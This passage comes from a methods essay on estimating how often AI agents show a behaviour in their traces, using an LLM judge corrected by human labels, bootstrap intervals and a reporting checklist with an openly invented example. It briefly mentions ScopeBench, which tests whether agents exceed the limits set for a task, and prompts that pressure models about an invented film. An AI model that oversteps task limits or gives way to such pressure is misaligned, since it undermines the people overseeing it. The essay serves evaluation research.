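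A bootstrap can handle all of this without a special formula. The researcher draws tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of each task together, and redraws the human-labelled traces in the same way. They then recalculate the corrected rate. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates is the interval. When comparing two agents on the same tasks, the researcher should keep each task's pair of results together. For data like Transluce's, redrawing users instead of sessions would make sense.

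### What no correction can repair

Both methods move the verifier's rate towards the rate human labellers would have reported. If the labellers used the wrong definition, the corrected rate will reflect it. For example, if they count a revision only when the agent admits an error, a verifier that agrees with them will be scored as correct, and the corrected rate will still leave out every silent revision. The two classifiers Young compared applied different definitions, so correcting each against its own definition would still leave two different rates.

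Relabelling also can't fix a comparison between conditions that don't measure the same thing. One of Crayton's prompts allowed the model to answer as if the invented film existed. A model that did so was partly following the prompt, so its answers weren't evidence of how models respond to pressure, however they were labelled.

Nor can correction restore evidence that a harness removed before the agent read it, or show what a censored run would have done next.

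### What to report

Researchers should always report the raw rate next to the corrected one. Which should be the headline depends on where the labels come from. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for a task, uses code to verify some violations and a judge to look for others. It treats the uncorrected total as a main result and the corrected total as a check, because the judge's error rates came from a pilot. That is cautious when the labels come from a different batch. If they come from a random sample of the traces being scored, I think the corrected rate should come first.

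The checklist below extends one by Fiedler to agent traces. The example is invented and continues the one with 100 human labels.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and definition | The agent gives up a stated hypothesis after a tool result refutes it. Silent revisions count |
| Unit and denominator | Traces. Every task contains one refuting result, so all 2,000 traces count |
| Agent and harness | One agent in ReAct; 1,000 tasks, two runs each |
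| What the verifier saw | Full reasoning, tool calls and untruncated tool outputs |
| Verifier | Named model and version, with the prompt and code published |
| Raw rate | 520 of 2,000 traces (26%) |
| Undecided labels | 40, counted as "no revision". Counting them as revisions gives 28% |
| Censored runs | 60, counted as "no revision". Leaving them out gives 27% |
| Human labels | 100 random traces, no two from the same task; two chemists who did not see the judge's labels |
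| Sensitivity | 22 of 34 (65%, interval 48% to 79%) |
| Specificity | 64 of 66 (97%, interval 90% to 99%) |
| Corrected rate | 36%, by PPI |
| 95% interval | 29% to 43%, counting labelling error and repeated tasks |
| Comparisons | None. A second agent would need its own human labels |

A summary that is safe to quote might read, "After a tool result refuted its hypothesis, the agent gave up the hypothesis in an estimated 36% of traces (95% interval 29% to 43%; uncorrected judge rate 26%)."
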